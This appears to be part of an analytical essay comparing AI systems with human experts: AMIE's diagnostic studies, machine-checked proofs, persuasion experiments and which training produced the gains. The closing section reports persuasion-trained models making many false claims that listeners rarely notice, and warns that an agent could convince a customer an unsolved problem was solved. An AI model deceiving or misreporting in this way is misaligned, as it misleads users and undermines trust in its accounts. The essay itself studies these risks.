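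In the first test, AMIE and 20 primary care physicians held text consultations with actors who played patients. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 qualities. Google tested a later version, which could also interpret images, in 105 scenarios with 25 actors. It generally diagnosed more accurately than the physicians, according to TechRider.ro's *Inteligența artificială de la Google depășește medicii în diagnosticarea erupțiilor cutanate* (2025). Ryutaro Tanno, one of AMIE's developers, called the new approach much cheaper than training on specialised data. However, physicians rarely diagnose strangers by text alone, so these tests suited AMIE better than the physicians.

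The results with real patients are more modest. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports on a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which 98 patients talked with AMIE before an appointment. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety. The physician noted that AMIE invented one piece of information, and stepped in to clarify something in five cases. Patients rated AMIE highly for listening and explaining, although some worried about confidentiality and whether they could trust it.

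Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) reports that the final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and among its first seven in 90%. Evaluators who didn't know which suggestions came from AMIE judged its diagnoses about as good overall as those of primary care physicians, but the physicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. AMIE worked without a physical examination or the full medical record, so the two weren't compared on equal terms.

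Clinicians answered a questionnaire after 60 of the 98 appointments. They had read AMIE's report before 44 of these appointments, and said it helped them prepare for 33. One clinician thought AMIE had done some harm by listing lymphoma as a possible diagnosis, which might have frightened the patient. The study had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE, and it did not show that anyone's health improved. It supports the claim that AMIE can be useful under supervision and can diagnose at roughly a physician's level, but not that it outperforms physicians with real patients.

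### Proofs can be checked

In mathematics, models have gone much further beyond people. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

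Such a checker can supply rewards in training, and it can also pick out a rare success from many failures when the model is in use. If a model finds a valid proof in only one attempt in 1,000, then with a checker and 5,000 independent attempts it has a 99% chance of finding at least one. A support agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of writing the right reply can't use this method, because the customer reads the first reply it sends. Llama did something similar in conversation by choosing among 12 replies, but its choice depended on a prediction of how people would react, which could be wrong.

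Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested leading AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Their evidence is about research, but conversation is also hard to evaluate, because a person may not know for months whether advice was good, and two people may want different things from the same reply. Mowshowitz's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra fits this pattern.

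Persuasion fits this pattern less well. Researchers could train models to persuade, since opinion change is measurable, but the models that beat the debaters had no special training in persuasion. Models may therefore outperform experts even at a measurable task they weren't specifically trained for. Wide knowledge and fast writing were enough for persuasion, but they would help less with a customer who needs one correct instruction or a patient who can take in only a few sentences.

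Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare open-ended task whose test results can be compared with real-world events, and sees the lack of a real-world effect as a warning about other open-ended tasks. The comparison is useful, but the test and the world differ mainly in whether people will listen. A tutor or support agent doesn't usually have this problem, because its users come looking for help.

### Which training deserves the credit

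Most comparisons with people test a finished product, which makes it hard to tell which part of its training produced the result. The persuasion and donation results can't separate the effects of pretraining, preference judgements, users' conversations and checked rewards. Pretraining supplies the facts, and Llama became more persuasive with more pretraining even when the later training stayed the same. Preference training may teach a model to write the confident, well-organised replies that readers like. Training on checked rewards may improve its reasoning about any subject. Developers may also have learned from users' conversations, as OpenAI did with ratings of ChatGPT.

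AMIE's case is only slightly clearer. Simulated consultations probably taught it to take a medical history, but its underlying language model already had a great deal of medical knowledge, and comparing AMIE with physicians doesn't show how much each contributed. Wongkamjan and colleagues' findings do suggest that CICERO's lead came mainly from planning, and thus largely from reinforcement learning, though the planner relied on a model of human moves trained by imitation.

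The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that change one kind of training and keep the rest the same. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, imitation alone left a model worse than Reddit users at summarising their own posts, and preference training made it better than they were. The 2025 persuasion study isolated the effect of training on outcomes, but its measurements compare models with one another, so they show how much the training helped and not whether a model outperformed people.

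Levine predicted in 2022 that agents trained directly on an end goal would do some interactive tasks much better than people. Models have since outperformed experts in at least one such task, persuasion by text, but there is much less evidence that training on an end goal was the reason. General-purpose assistants outperformed experts when given an instruction to persuade. CICERO has the best claim to have beaten people through goal-directed training, but it planned moves in a game with clear rules. None of these systems surpassed people by applying offline reinforcement learning to a log of human conversations.

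Levine had named two uncertainties that help explain this. The first was how well existing algorithms would work when much of what matters in a conversation is hidden in the speakers' minds. The second was how far pretraining could reduce the data that reinforcement learning needs for each task. For persuasion, pretraining and general post-training turned out to be enough without any task-specific data. Levine's method could still be better for tasks in which success depends on a long sequence of moves, but nobody has shown this in tests against skilled people.

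### Persuasion and deception

Levine also warned that agents trained with reinforcement learning would probably be much more effective at advertising, sales and disinformation than models that only imitate. The same knowledge of people that lets an agent solve a customer's problem could also let it convince the customer that an unsolved problem had been solved. Levine did not think all influence was bad, and gave the example of a tutor who makes a lesson seem more interesting than it is.

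The 2025 study supports part of the warning. Choosing replies by their effect on opinion made Llama more persuasive and less accurate, although nobody had asked for false claims. Nearly 30% of the claims from the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions were wrong, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims did not seem to make them persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell further and it became no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

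False claims may still do harm, because listeners rarely notice them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. When a model makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, the distinction blurs even if it isn't trying to deceive, because few people can inspect so many reasons in that time.

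Levine expected the risk to come from training agents to pursue a goal, and hoped researchers would learn to infer a hidden agent's aims from its conversations. That could help against a covert campaign, but it would help less against an assistant that is openly persuasive but gets its facts wrong. In that case, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue, accuracy will depend more on whoever builds and deploys the model than on the audience.
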